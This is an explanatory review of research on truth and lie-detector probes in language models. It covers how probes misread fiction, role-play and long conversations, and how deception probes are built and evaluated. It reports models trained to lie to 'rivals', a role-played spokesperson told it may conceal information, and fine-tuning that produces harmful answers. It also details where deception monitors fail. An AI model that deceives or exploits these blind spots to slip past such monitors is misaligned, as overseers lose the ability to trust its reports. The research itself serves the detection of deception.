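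They then tested how much a truth probe changes when they change which statements count as true. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from false, synthetic and fictional ones, and from noise made of random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations. Next they relabelled one group, such as the fictional statements, as true and trained the probe again. Finally they counted how many ordinary true statements, such as ones about real cities, the two probes classified differently.

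In the first version of the experiment, with 16 models, the fictional statements lay further from the true ones than the synthetic statements did. The distances in the three domains were 2.28, 1.30 and 1.41 for fictional statements and 0.58, 0.44 and 0.33 for synthetic ones. Counting synthetic statements as true changed up to about 40 per cent of verdicts, with the largest changes for word definitions, while counting fictional statements as true changed at most 8.2 per cent. The researchers inferred that the stability of a model's truth judgements depends more on how familiar the content is than on its linguistic form.

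The distances and the changed verdicts may be the same finding. In the following invented example, a statement counts as true if its score is above 1. Each new rule gives the relabelled group the same score as a typical true statement.

| Statement | Activations (x₁, x₂) | Original rule: x₁ | Fiction counted as true: x₁ + x₂/3 | Synthetic counted as true: x₁ − 10x₂/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical true | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
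| Slightly unusual true | (2, 0.4) | 2 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| Typical false | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fictional | (0, 6) | 0 | 2 | −20 |
| Synthetic | (0, −0.6) | 0 | −0.2 | 2 |

The fictional group is far away on the second coordinate, so a small weight there is enough to include it. The synthetic group is close, so including it takes a weight ten times as large. That weight magnifies small differences among ordinary statements, so the slightly unusual true statement loses its label. A group that is far away for any reason, such as spelling or subject matter, would therefore seem to leave the model's judgements stable.

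The result also depends on the probe. The figures of 40 and 8.2 per cent come from sAwMIL, whereas the first version of the experiment used a difference-of-means probe and gave the opposite order. Counting fiction as true changed 23.9 per cent of verdicts for cities, 48.0 per cent for medicines and 17.0 per cent for words, while counting synthetic statements as true changed 1.1, 5.0 and 9.3 per cent. This is expected from the geometry, because a distant group shifts an average more than a near one. The researchers attributed the result to a fault in the difference-of-means probe, not to instability in the models. That is reasonable, but sAwMIL's result also depends on the groups' positions.

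### Smaller effects in the revised experiment

A later version of the experiment covers 21 models and adds a second synthetic group, whose names follow the letter patterns of the fictional names instead of the real ones. This controls for spelling, since Dothraki and Na'vi words look quite different from English ones. The table totals the sAwMIL verdicts for all 21 models on ordinary true statements, with 14,301 verdicts for medicines and 12,600 for words.

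| Group counted as true | Medicines: newly judged true | Medicines: no longer judged true | Medicines: all changes | Words: newly judged true | Words: no longer judged true | Words: all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, letters like real names | 844 | 384 | 8.6% | 1,368 | 522 | 15.0% |
| Synthetic, letters like fictional names | 377 | 396 | 5.4% | 735 | 586 | 10.5% |
| All fictional | 604 | 237 | 5.9% | 1,024 | 528 | 12.3% |
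| Fictional, true in the story | 306 | 252 | 3.9% | 750 | 500 | 9.9% |
| Noise | 222 | 389 | 4.3% | 487 | 495 | 7.8% |

The changes are much smaller than the 40 per cent in the first version. Once the letter patterns match, the contrast between synthetic and fictional statements mostly disappears, with the synthetic ones changing slightly fewer verdicts in both domains. The two synthetic groups are equally unfamiliar, but one adds many more statements to the true side than the other. Unless the groups differ greatly in size, linguistic form has a considerable effect on this part of the result.

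The researchers focus on the statements that a probe no longer judges true, because they consider a withdrawn judgement a stronger sign of instability. For medicines, familiar fiction causes 237 of these, fewer than synthetic statements do (384 and 396). But noise causes 389, so relabelling unfamiliar names has about the same effect as relabelling random numbers. For words, all five groups cause roughly 500 to 590. If familiarity has an effect here, it appears in medicines and hardly at all in words.

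Results from prompting support the familiarity explanation better. The researchers put a list of statements into the prompt, to be taken as true, rather than working with the models' activations. They then had each model judge ordinary true statements by choosing among three answers, and measured how many it accepted without the list but rejected with it.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Words |
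|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, letters like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, letters like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| All fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

These are median rates across the models. Synthetic statements with fiction-like names caused about twice as many rejections as fictional statements, so letter patterns can't account for the difference. The ranking was similar with shorter lists. A model may just become more cautious in its answers after reading 100 statements about places it has never encountered, so the rates don't necessarily mean that its knowledge of real cities became less stable.

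### Familiar or fictional

To check that the synthetic names were unfamiliar, the researchers measured the average probability that each model gave to the tokens of the names in a statement. The values for Llama-3.3-70B are typical:

| Statements | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.248 | 0.385 | 0.105 |
| False | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.099 |
| All fictional | 0.182 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
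| Fictional, true in the story | 0.184 | 0.105 | 0.034 |
| Synthetic, either kind | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.004 |

The synthetic names are clearly less familiar than the fictional ones. The gap is almost ninefold for cities but less than twofold for medicines. Part of the high value for fictional cities probably comes from real places in the same sentence, such as Rhode Island. The measure is also a poor indicator of familiarity with the claim as a whole, because false statements score almost as high as true ones.

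Every fictional group in the experiment is familiar and every unfamiliar group is synthetic, so the results cannot separate the effect of a name's familiarity from the effect of its being classed as fiction. Suppose a model has a category for fiction that includes Quahog. Even with a prompt full of such places, it could disregard them and answer questions about real cities as before. It could not do this with Staakess, because the name does not indicate whether the place is fictional, obscure or misspelt. Fictional names would then disturb the model less than synthetic names, even if familiarity had no effect of its own.

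A design that could separate the two explanations needs all four combinations:

| | Fictional | Not fictional |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Bikini Bottom, Quahog | Places that people once reported in earnest, such as Frisland, an island on sixteenth-century maps that does not exist |
| **Unfamiliar** | Missing from the experiment | Staakess, if the text presents it as a real place |

The missing condition is hard to supply with isolated sentences. A town from an unpublished novel would be both unfamiliar and fictional, but without context the model could not distinguish its name from Staakess. The context has to establish that the town is fictional, so an experimenter could introduce Staakess in the opening of a story for one run and in a geographical report for another. The name would be equally new in both. If the model's activations at "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" differed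 between the two runs in a way that held for new stories and reports, familiarity could not explain the difference. The passages would need similar vocabulary, because otherwise the probe might only detect which words came before.

Another check takes less work because it can use the existing data, in which some fictional places are famous and others are known to few people. If familiarity explains the results, the obscure places should behave almost like synthetic names. If the model has a category for fiction, this should happen only when it fails to recognise those places as fictional. The check wouldn't fully separate the two explanations, but a sharp difference between obscure fictional names and synthetic names of equal probability would be evidence against familiarity as the only explanation.

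A model's familiarity with fiction may come largely from factual text. The researchers collected many of the fictional names from Wikipedia lists and other encyclopedic pages, and a model may have seen them there as well as in stories. An activation pattern shared by these names could reflect how reference works write about fiction.

### True in the story, false in the story

The fictional statements include claims that are correct within their stories and claims that are not. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in the cartoon and its negation is incorrect, although Bikini Bottom is not a real place. A model has to distinguish the two to answer questions about the cartoon. It might do so with the same truth direction it uses for real claims, or it might keep a separate record of what holds in each story.

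There is reason to expect correct claims about fictional worlds and the real world to share at least some of their truth signal. In the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the signal came from comparing a claim with a memorised association. If a large model makes a similar comparison and has memorised where Bikini Bottom is, a correct claim about its location could produce much the same signal as one about Paris.

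The relabelling test cannot settle this. In the first version, counting all the fictional statements as true changed 48.0 per cent of the difference-of-means probe's verdicts on medicines, while counting only those that are true in the story changed 1.0 per cent. This contrast can arise even if the model does not distinguish fictional statements that are true in the story from those that are not, so it does not show that the model already placed the first group among the true statements.

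Suppose there are 1,000 true, 1,000 false and 400 fictional statements, half of the fictional ones are true in their story, and all the fictional ones lie at the same distant point. Before relabelling, fiction makes up none of the true class and 29 per cent of the other class, so it shifts the difference between the two class averages away from fiction. If the experimenter relabels all 400 as true, these shares swap and fiction shifts the difference equally far in the opposite direction. If the experimenter relabels only the 200 that are true in the story, each class has 1,200 members and fiction makes up 17 per cent of both. Its effects on the two averages then cancel, and the probe moves only half as far as when all 400 are relabelled.

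The revised sAwMIL results also show no clear sign of the distinction. Counting only the claims that are true in the story causes fewer changes overall than counting all the fictional claims, but it also relabels fewer statements. For medicines, the probe no longer judges 252 statements true when counting only the claims that are true in the story, compared with 237 when counting all the fictional claims.

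In the prompting test, lists of claims that are true in the story led to fewer rejections than mixed lists (0.17 against 0.27 for cities). The models may have distinguished the correct claims from the incorrect ones. However, a mixed list can also present both a claim and its negation as true, and this contradiction might lead to more rejections even if the model has no information about the story.

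A more direct test would be to train a truth probe only on statements about real places, then apply it to pairs such as "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" and "Bikini Bottom is in the Atlantic Ocean", which both name a real ocean and don't contain "not". If the probe consistently scored the Pacific version higher, across many stories and after controlling for how probable the wording is, real and fictional claims would share at least part of a truth direction, and the probe would be responding to what texts agree on. If it scored both versions the same, a second probe, trained on pairs from some stories and tested on others, could show whether the model represents truth within fiction elsewhere.

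## A lie detector that also reacts to fiction

A probe used as a lie detector labels output as either honest or dishonest. A short story fits neither label, because most of its sentences are untrue but deceive nobody. A study posted on an online forum in June 2024 tested such a detector on fiction, code, sums and opinions, and found that it also reacted to fiction. The study was not peer reviewed, and most of its tests used only a few dozen prompts, so its results are preliminary. Later research has reported the same kind of false alarm.

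### Sensitivity and specificity

A lie detector's sensitivity is the share of lies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other texts that it does not flag. A detector that flags every text has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Specificity matters most when lies are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 responses are lies, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 9 lies and about 50 honest responses, so roughly 85 per cent of its alarms are false.

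Specificity also depends on which honest texts the test includes. If a detector correctly passes 98 per cent of factual answers but only 20 per cent of stories, its specificity is 0.98 on a test without stories and 0.72 on a test where a third of the honest texts are stories. According to the forum study, earlier work had concentrated on sensitivity and had tested detectors mainly on material similar to their training data.

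### One statement under two instructions

The detector follows a method by Zou and colleagues, described in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The experimenter places the same factual statement after two opposite instructions, one to be honest and one to be untruthful, and subtracts the activations for one version from those for the other. After repeating this for many statements, the experimenter uses the first principal component of the differences as the honesty direction.

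The forum study computed this direction at each layer of a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, then fitted a classifier to weight the layers. This gave every token of the model's output a score from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest).

The statement is the same under both instructions, so its vocabulary can't explain the direction. But a model instructed to be untruthful is also being asked to pretend, and a true statement becomes a less likely continuation. A direction derived from these pairs could therefore reflect honesty, pretence or likelihood. If it reflects pretence, it could also respond to fiction, since writing fiction involves pretence too.

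### What set the detector off

The detector scored Mistral's responses to several types of request. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts, but the tests of code and reasoning were more informal and didn't use a prepared set of prompts.

| Type of request | Example | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A fact about the Eiffel Tower | Honest |
| Lie | A lie about the Eiffel Tower | Dishonest |
| Unanswerable question | The ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion" | Dishonest |
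| Factual writing | A history of the Silk Road | Mostly honest |
| Fiction | A story about a robot's first emotions | Much more often dishonest |
| Code | A program that prints "do as i say" ten times | Dishonest, though the code was correct |
| Sum with an invented word | Spending 3 out of 10 "qubiots" | Dishonest, though the answer was correct |
| Opinion | A favourite colour | Mostly honest |

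The detector was sensitive to requested lies, and about three-quarters of the time it scored lies below 0.1 and facts above 0.8. Its scores also depended on the answer, not just the request. When a prompt asked Mistral to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works, the model instead praised his influence on literature, and the detector scored the answer as honest. It was less reliable at distinguishing a lie from a description of one. In one response, it rated the text as dishonest while Mistral described a misconception, then as honest once Mistral began to correct it.

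On 143 answerable and unanswerable questions, the detector gave clearly lower scores to the invented answers. But a question about "Grinmoss Potion" sounds like an invitation to write fantasy. The difference shrank when the author kept only plainer questions, such as who painted a certain picture, so part of the detector's apparent success at catching invented facts may have been a reaction to fiction.

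The fiction test used only 20 prompts for stories and 20 for factual writing, so its rates are uncertain. If a detector flagged 18 of 20 stories, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. The prompts were also not matched in pairs, so the two groups differed in subject and style as well as in whether Mistral was free to invent.

### Recall, unfamiliar wording or negation

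The author concluded that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. This would explain the false alarms on stories, code and reasoning, as well as the alarms on invented answers. Opinions are harder to explain this way, since Mistral has no favourite colour to recall. The author suggested that common opinions may be so frequent in the training data that stating one resembles recalling a fact.

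Unfamiliar wording explains some results better. The detector reacted strongly to the program that prints "do as i say", but much less to one that prints "hello world", the traditional first exercise for programmers. It also reacted more to the sum with qubiots than to the same sum with dollars, although only the noun differs. The author's explanation, "not recalling", also fits these results if Mistral has memorised the familiar versions, but then the two explanations lead to almost the same predictions.

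Negation was a third influence on the detector's score. The detector flagged correct "no" answers to questions such as whether dogs can breathe underwater. When the author supplied the answer to "Do you like dogs?", the detector flagged "No" and not "Yes". It also flagged Mistral's statements that the model had no personal preferences. Negation can't explain why the detector flagged the stories, but it shows that at least one irrelevant feature affected the score.

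When a model recites the opening of a famous novel, it is recalling fiction. If the detector did not react to the recitation but did react to a newly written story, recall or familiarity would explain its behaviour better than a category for fiction. Obscure but true facts would then help to separate recall from familiarity. The study included neither test.

The results also varied between models. A detector built in the same way for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, hardly reacted to fiction, code or reasoning, but it also missed invented answers. One for Wizard-Vicuna 7B reacted to code and reasoning, and more weakly to fiction. The method therefore does not always produce false alarms.

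### Teaching the detector to ignore fiction

The author then tried to fix the Mistral detector by adding fiction to its training data. Each lie now appeared in two pairs, one with a fact and one with the opening of a story, and both the fact and the story counted as honest. The principal-component method and the difference-of-means direction both failed on this data, but logistic regression worked very well.

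A simplified example shows why. Let x₁ be the original honesty signal, which scores fiction like a lie, and let x₂ measure how much a text reads like a story.

| Text | Activations (x₁, x₂) | Logistic regression: x₁ + x₂/5 | Difference of means: x₁ + 5x₂ − 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | (1, 0) | 1 | −11 |
| Lie | (−1, 0) | −1 | −13 |
| Fiction | (−1, 10) | 1 | 37 |

The honest class, half facts and half fiction, averages (0, 5), and the lies average (−1, 0). Their difference is (1, 5), so style gets five times the weight of honesty and the probe labels facts as dishonest. Moving the threshold would not help much in practice, because small variations in style would outweigh the difference between a fact and a lie. Principal components have the same weakness. A fact and a lie differ by 2 on the first coordinate, while a story and a lie differ by 10 on the second, so the first component points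 almost entirely towards style. Logistic regression gives style only enough weight to move fiction across the threshold.

The real activations behaved similarly. The author found no clean separation in the middle layers using principal components. In a late layer, stories separated from lies far more clearly than facts did, probably because stories use different words. Logistic regression separated both kinds of pair at layer 15. Afterwards, the detector still distinguished requested lies from facts but no longer scored stories as dishonest. The author got the same results when a different model wrote the test prompts. Answers to unanswerable questions fell in between.

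After the repair, the detector still gave the same false alarms on code and reasoning. In the simplified example, code might differ from facts along a third coordinate. The training pairs contain no code, so fitting the probe to them does not train it to exclude code.

A successful repair also doesn't require a category for fiction. The probe in the example exempts any text that reads like a story, including a lie told as one. "Jimmy's World", the invented newspaper story presented as fact, would be a good test. If the repaired detector flagged such reports but not openly fictional stories in the same style, it would be responding to something closer to the author's stance.

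### Truth probes on new subjects

Another forum post from 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about a related kind of probe. It tested about 1,500 truth probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets covered subjects such as city locations, film reviews and school science. The post measured "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the best accuracy of any probe trained on that dataset.

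Of the probes in the middle and late layers, 36 per cent recovered more than 80 per cent of the accuracy. The best, a difference-of-means direction fitted to a dataset about the topics of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8 per cent on average. The post used TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers often sound plausible, to check whether the probes were only detecting likely text. Of the probes that recovered more than 80 per cent, 94.6 per cent appeared to detect more than likelihood.

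Readers questioned the measure in the comments. If the best accuracy on a two-choice dataset were only 60 per cent, random guessing would score 50 per cent and so recover 83 per cent of that accuracy. The author replied that the best accuracies had looked sensible, but the post did not list them.

Even a perfect result would be little evidence of how a probe scores fiction. Every dataset had correct and incorrect answers, and most of the tests checked only whether a probe scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one. A probe can do this on all 18 datasets and still give every story a low score.

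### False alarms in later deception probes

The problem persisted in 2026. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for Gemma 2 9B that, much like the 2024 detector, contrasts an honest persona with a dishonest one. It flagged many harmless examples of fiction, which they report as a qualitative observation without a rate. They also note that Parrack and colleagues had found similar false alarms on fiction and role-play in 2025.

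Role-play can also lead the probe to flag a truthful answer as deceptive. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to omit or play down information. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

They propose a set of specialised probes, each trained with instructions for a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or an overt lie. The general probe had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Using the test results to choose the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. A single probe chosen on separate data reached only 0.721. The overt-lie probe classified the Boeing answer correctly. None of these averages measures false alarms on stories.

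The researchers also trained probes on harmless contrasts, including jokes and role-play, and the scores of these probes clustered apart from those of the deception probes. The activations may therefore distinguish playful pretence from deception, even if a general honesty probe does not. Confirming this would require a test on actual stories, because the scores came from deception tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues built two tests that help show what the Zou method may be detecting. In one, the true answer was much less likely than the false one. In the other, the true answer broke a formatting instruction that the false one followed. A probe that tracked only truth would have an AUC of 1 on both tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Zou probe scored 0.588 on the first and 0.069 on the second. The first result fits the idea that unfamiliar wording lowers the honesty score. The second shows that the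 probe strongly associated honesty with following instructions. That association can't explain the false alarms on requested stories, because a model that writes a story on request is following instructions.

Part of the difficulty comes from the examples used to test deception probes. Chat models are reluctant to deceive, so researchers often place them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the model may then only be following an instruction to play a deceptive character. If such scenarios are more common in the deceptive examples than in the honest ones, a probe can score better by detecting fiction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds that role-play might change what the model believes, in which case its answer would not be a lie.

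Researchers also disagree about whether a lie detector is wrong to flag fiction. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief for some purpose, which excludes an openly fictional story. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, which on its own could include much of a novel. They acknowledge that a method for making models honest might also make them refuse harmless fictional role-play.

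Von Klinski and colleagues count falsehoods told in character as lies, because they may mislead a user whatever the model's reason. If a model playing a British wizard affirms that winged horses are living animals, their ideal detector would flag the answer. The new probe they trained to meet this standard had an average AUC of 0.980 on Llama's answers, and it did worst on the wizard (0.914) and a citizen from *Star Trek* (0.919). By the standard of the 2024 study, a better score on these characters would mean more false alarms on fiction.

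Published false-alarm rates don't show whether a probe also reacts to fiction, because they depend on the texts used to set the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979 and caught 56.8 per cent of cases when it was allowed to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the threshold was set for an earlier, widely used probe. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent. A probe with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on neutral responses may still flag most short stories, so an evaluation has to report the rate for fiction separately.

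## Role-play and long conversations

When a chat model role-plays, much of what it writes is untrue in the way a novel is untrue. Honesty probes often misclassify this as lying, as they do with fiction. In a long conversation, a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers at the start may later rank the same answers in the opposite order.

### A direction fitted to survive "opposite day"

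Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked such a direction through conversations with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling "yes" from "no". They ran every question with both answers, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Because they supplied the answers themselves, they could score both, whichever one the model would have given.

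Balanced questions leave another confound. Developers train chat models to answer correctly, so the factual answer is usually also the expected one. To separate the two, the researchers gave Gemma a short exchange in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and non-factual answers now scored higher along the direction than factual ones.

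The direction could therefore have been tracking the expected answer all along. Lampinen and colleagues refitted it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples, in which the factual answer is sometimes expected and sometimes not, and used this sturdier direction from then on. They summarised its performance with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. For the question "Can sound travel through a vacuum?", if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means that non-factual answers score higher on balance.

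### Conversations that reverse it

In one of the two main conversations, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss the model's consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as though Gemma had produced them. At successive points, they tested the direction on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

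By the end of both conversations, the margin on the topic's own questions had turned negative, while the margin on general questions stayed roughly where it was. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
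| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret because, for the consciousness questions, "factual" means that the model denies having experiences, and not everyone would accept that label.

The direction reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on replaying another model's words. It appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality could be detected, and lasted through the later layers. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter one changed little, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of a long context. Results on the general questions were stable only for the fitted direction. A method that looks for directions without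 labels, by requiring consistent answers to yes-or-no questions, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

The changes can also reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies, and the margin on chakras questions moved part of the way back. These quick reversals support the conclusion of Lampinen and colleagues that the direction follows the role the model is playing, and that the model's knowledge has not fundamentally changed.

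### Similar subjects in an openly fictional story

The same study tested fiction. A user asked for a story, the model's turn contained one, and the questions followed. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the direction had hardly changed. After a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test, the margin moved somewhat more, but still much less than in the conversations.

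If the direction only followed what the recent text had claimed, the story about the conscious model should have moved it about as much as the conversation on the same subject. The difference in their effects is some evidence that the network handles openly invented claims differently from claims the model makes in its own voice.

The comparison is not a minimal pair, because the stories and the conversations are different texts and a conversation gives the model many turns to take up a position. There are also only two stories. A more basic problem is that the questions come after the story has ended. A user who reads a story and then asks "Do you experience qualia?" is talking to the assistant again, and the assistant has not yet said anything about its own experiences. The shift may be weak only because the model had returned to its usual role.

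A closer test would present the same consciousness dialogue, word for word, once as a real exchange and once as a scene in a story the user had requested. The questions would need to be asked both during the scene and after it. If the results after the scene differed from those after the real exchange, that would show that the framing matters. Asking during the scene would show where claims fall along the direction while the fiction is still going on.

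### Historical characters and harmful advice

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes what a truth probe reads. They concentrated on historical figures because it is hard to say what an invented character should take to be true. For each figure they had a language model write four groups of statements. These are examples for Charles Darwin:

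| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |
| **False today** | A luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |

The main comparison is between falsehoods that were widely believed in Darwin's time, such as the existence of the aether, and falsehoods that had already been rejected, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. If playing Darwin changes what the model treats as true, it should treat the first kind as more true relative to the second.

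The researchers used four methods to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play fifteen historical characters: a system prompt (standing instructions at the top of the conversation), biographical questions and answers, fine-tuning on replies written in character, and Open Character Training, which is more thorough. They also examined models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which can produce "emergent misalignment", where a model gives harmful answers on subjects far from its training data. They trained their linear probes on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements.

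Every method favoured the accepted falsehoods over the rejected ones, but by far too little to place them among the true statements. The researchers scaled the scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. In a late layer of Llama, Open Character Training raised the scores of accepted falsehoods by 0.20 relative to rejected ones, while ordinary fine-tuning on a character produced no clear rise. Fine-tuning on harmful advice raised the scores of denials of historical atrocities by 0.29 in Llama and 0.16 in Qwen, but barely changed those of plain factual falsehoods.

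They then tested how firmly the models held to their claims. After a model made a false claim, the user replied with a challenge such as "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives the share of false claims that each model then defended.

| Training | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a historical character | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 42% |
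| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | 56% | 43% |

In their summary of the study, Sturgeon and colleagues give the example of a model that claims the aether exists while playing Darwin. When the user objects, the model replies, still in character, that it is not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. They interpret such withdrawals as a sign that the claim was only part of the performance.

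The withdrawal could also be in character, since the instructions for Darwin describe a modest man who acknowledges uncertainty, and the aether lay outside his field. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the same character models defended 64.9 per cent of the statements that were true and that their figures would have accepted. Whether a statement was true evidently still influenced the replies.

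The comparison with harmful advice is looser than the table suggests, because one set of models defended outdated science and the other defended claims such as atrocity denial. A general tendency to defend any claim doesn't explain the high rates, because the models trained on harmful advice defended ordinary truths less often (35 per cent for Llama and 21 per cent for Qwen). But they also defended harmless false claims at high rates, including kinds whose probe scores had barely changed. Whether a model defends a claim is evidently separate from whether the probe scores it as true. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* goes further and argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing a believer, which would also defend it.

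In a result especially relevant to fiction, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate falsehoods the character would have accepted from those it would have rejected. The probe was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine similarity of −0.003). The activations therefore contain information about what a character would endorse that the truth probe does not use. Some of the accuracy may come from differences in wording, because the two groups of falsehoods were written from different instructions.

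If the same held for fictional characters, a network could represent what is true for Gandalf without moving those claims along its truth direction. The researchers' wider set includes Gandalf and nine other fictional characters, with claims that are true in their worlds, but the main results cover only the historical figures.

### Instructions, layers and difficulty

A direction's meaning can change even without role-play. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared two sets of probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on plain statements and the other on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular in many layers, while differently worded instructions produced similar directions.

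The cue to reply seems to affect the direction a great deal. When the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for plain statements. An irrelevant opening ("Green table running bright"), with "Answer:" at the end, also changed the direction, though less than a request to judge correctness did. A probe can still work when the directions are perpendicular, and for simple facts, probes fitted to plain statements failed on instructed ones only in certain layers. Still, a direction fitted to isolated statements may be unreliable when a model is about to answer someone.

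In early layers (4 to 10), probes fitted to sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning that they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. A fairly simple explanation is that the probes may have found a direction that tracks whether a city and a country belong together. Adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves the pair unchanged, so such a direction would rank the negated sentences backwards. By the middle layers, probes fitted to the plain sentences also worked on the negated ones.

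Models can represent harder claims along yet another direction. A probe fitted to claims about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on claims that required counting among five cities. A probe fitted to the counting claims reached 0.82, so the model did represent the information that the first probe failed to detect.

### Whether the studies conflict

Lampinen and colleagues found a complete reversal, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that most role-play hardly moved the truth scores. Both results can be right, because the experiments measured different things.

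Lampinen and colleagues took activations at an answer in the model's own turn. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the false statements were in the user's turn, as von Klinski and colleagues point out. A claim that the character makes may well score differently from a claim that somebody puts to the character. Lampinen and colleagues also fitted their probe to answers in a chat, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs to bare statements and then applied it to chats. This transfer worked in layer 56 of Llama, with an AUC of 0.92 on ordinary true and false statements, but was no better than chance in layers 24 to 30. Some of the additional analyses by Sturgeon and colleagues use layer 30 and therefore deserve little weight.

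The subject of the preceding text may matter even more. The chakras conversation is entirely about chakras. The characters' training data consisted of replies to general questions, such as whether people can change or which smell brings back memories, and much of it probably had nothing to do with the aether. Questions about the aether may therefore resemble Lampinen's general questions, which also stayed stable.

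Opposite day is openly a game, yet it reversed the first version of the direction within a few turns, so an exchange does not have to be presented as real to have this effect. The stories and the historical characters were also open pretence, but they did not reverse the direction. A direct comparison would follow a conversation in which Darwin argues for the aether with yes-or-no questions, and measure the activations at the model's own answers.

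### Two readings of a reversed direction

Suppose that a direction scores "chakras have spiritual power" as false at the start of a conversation and as true at the end. One possibility is that the direction has always meant something like "true in this context", and the conversation has changed what counts as true. The model then treats the claim as true within the conversation, much as a viewer of SpongeBob SquarePants accepts that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific. Another possibility is that the direction no longer measures any kind of truth and instead tracks something that used to coincide with it, such as the reply that the situation calls for.

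Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how the second possibility can arise. In his game, a prompt states that an "access flag" is 0 or 1, and a user, either an ally or a rival, asks for its value. Training rewarded a version of Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 in the final layer on conversations with rivals. The true value and the required answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so the probe could have learned either. Because they are always opposite with rivals, an AUC of 0.006 for the true value is also an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer.

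The flag has no value outside the game. "The flag is 1" is true because the prompt states it, just as a fact in a story is true because the text establishes it. The probe had tracked the required reply instead of what was true in the scenario, but probes don't always do this. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value, and in those models, probes fitted on the ally cases still distinguished the flag's true value well above chance, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

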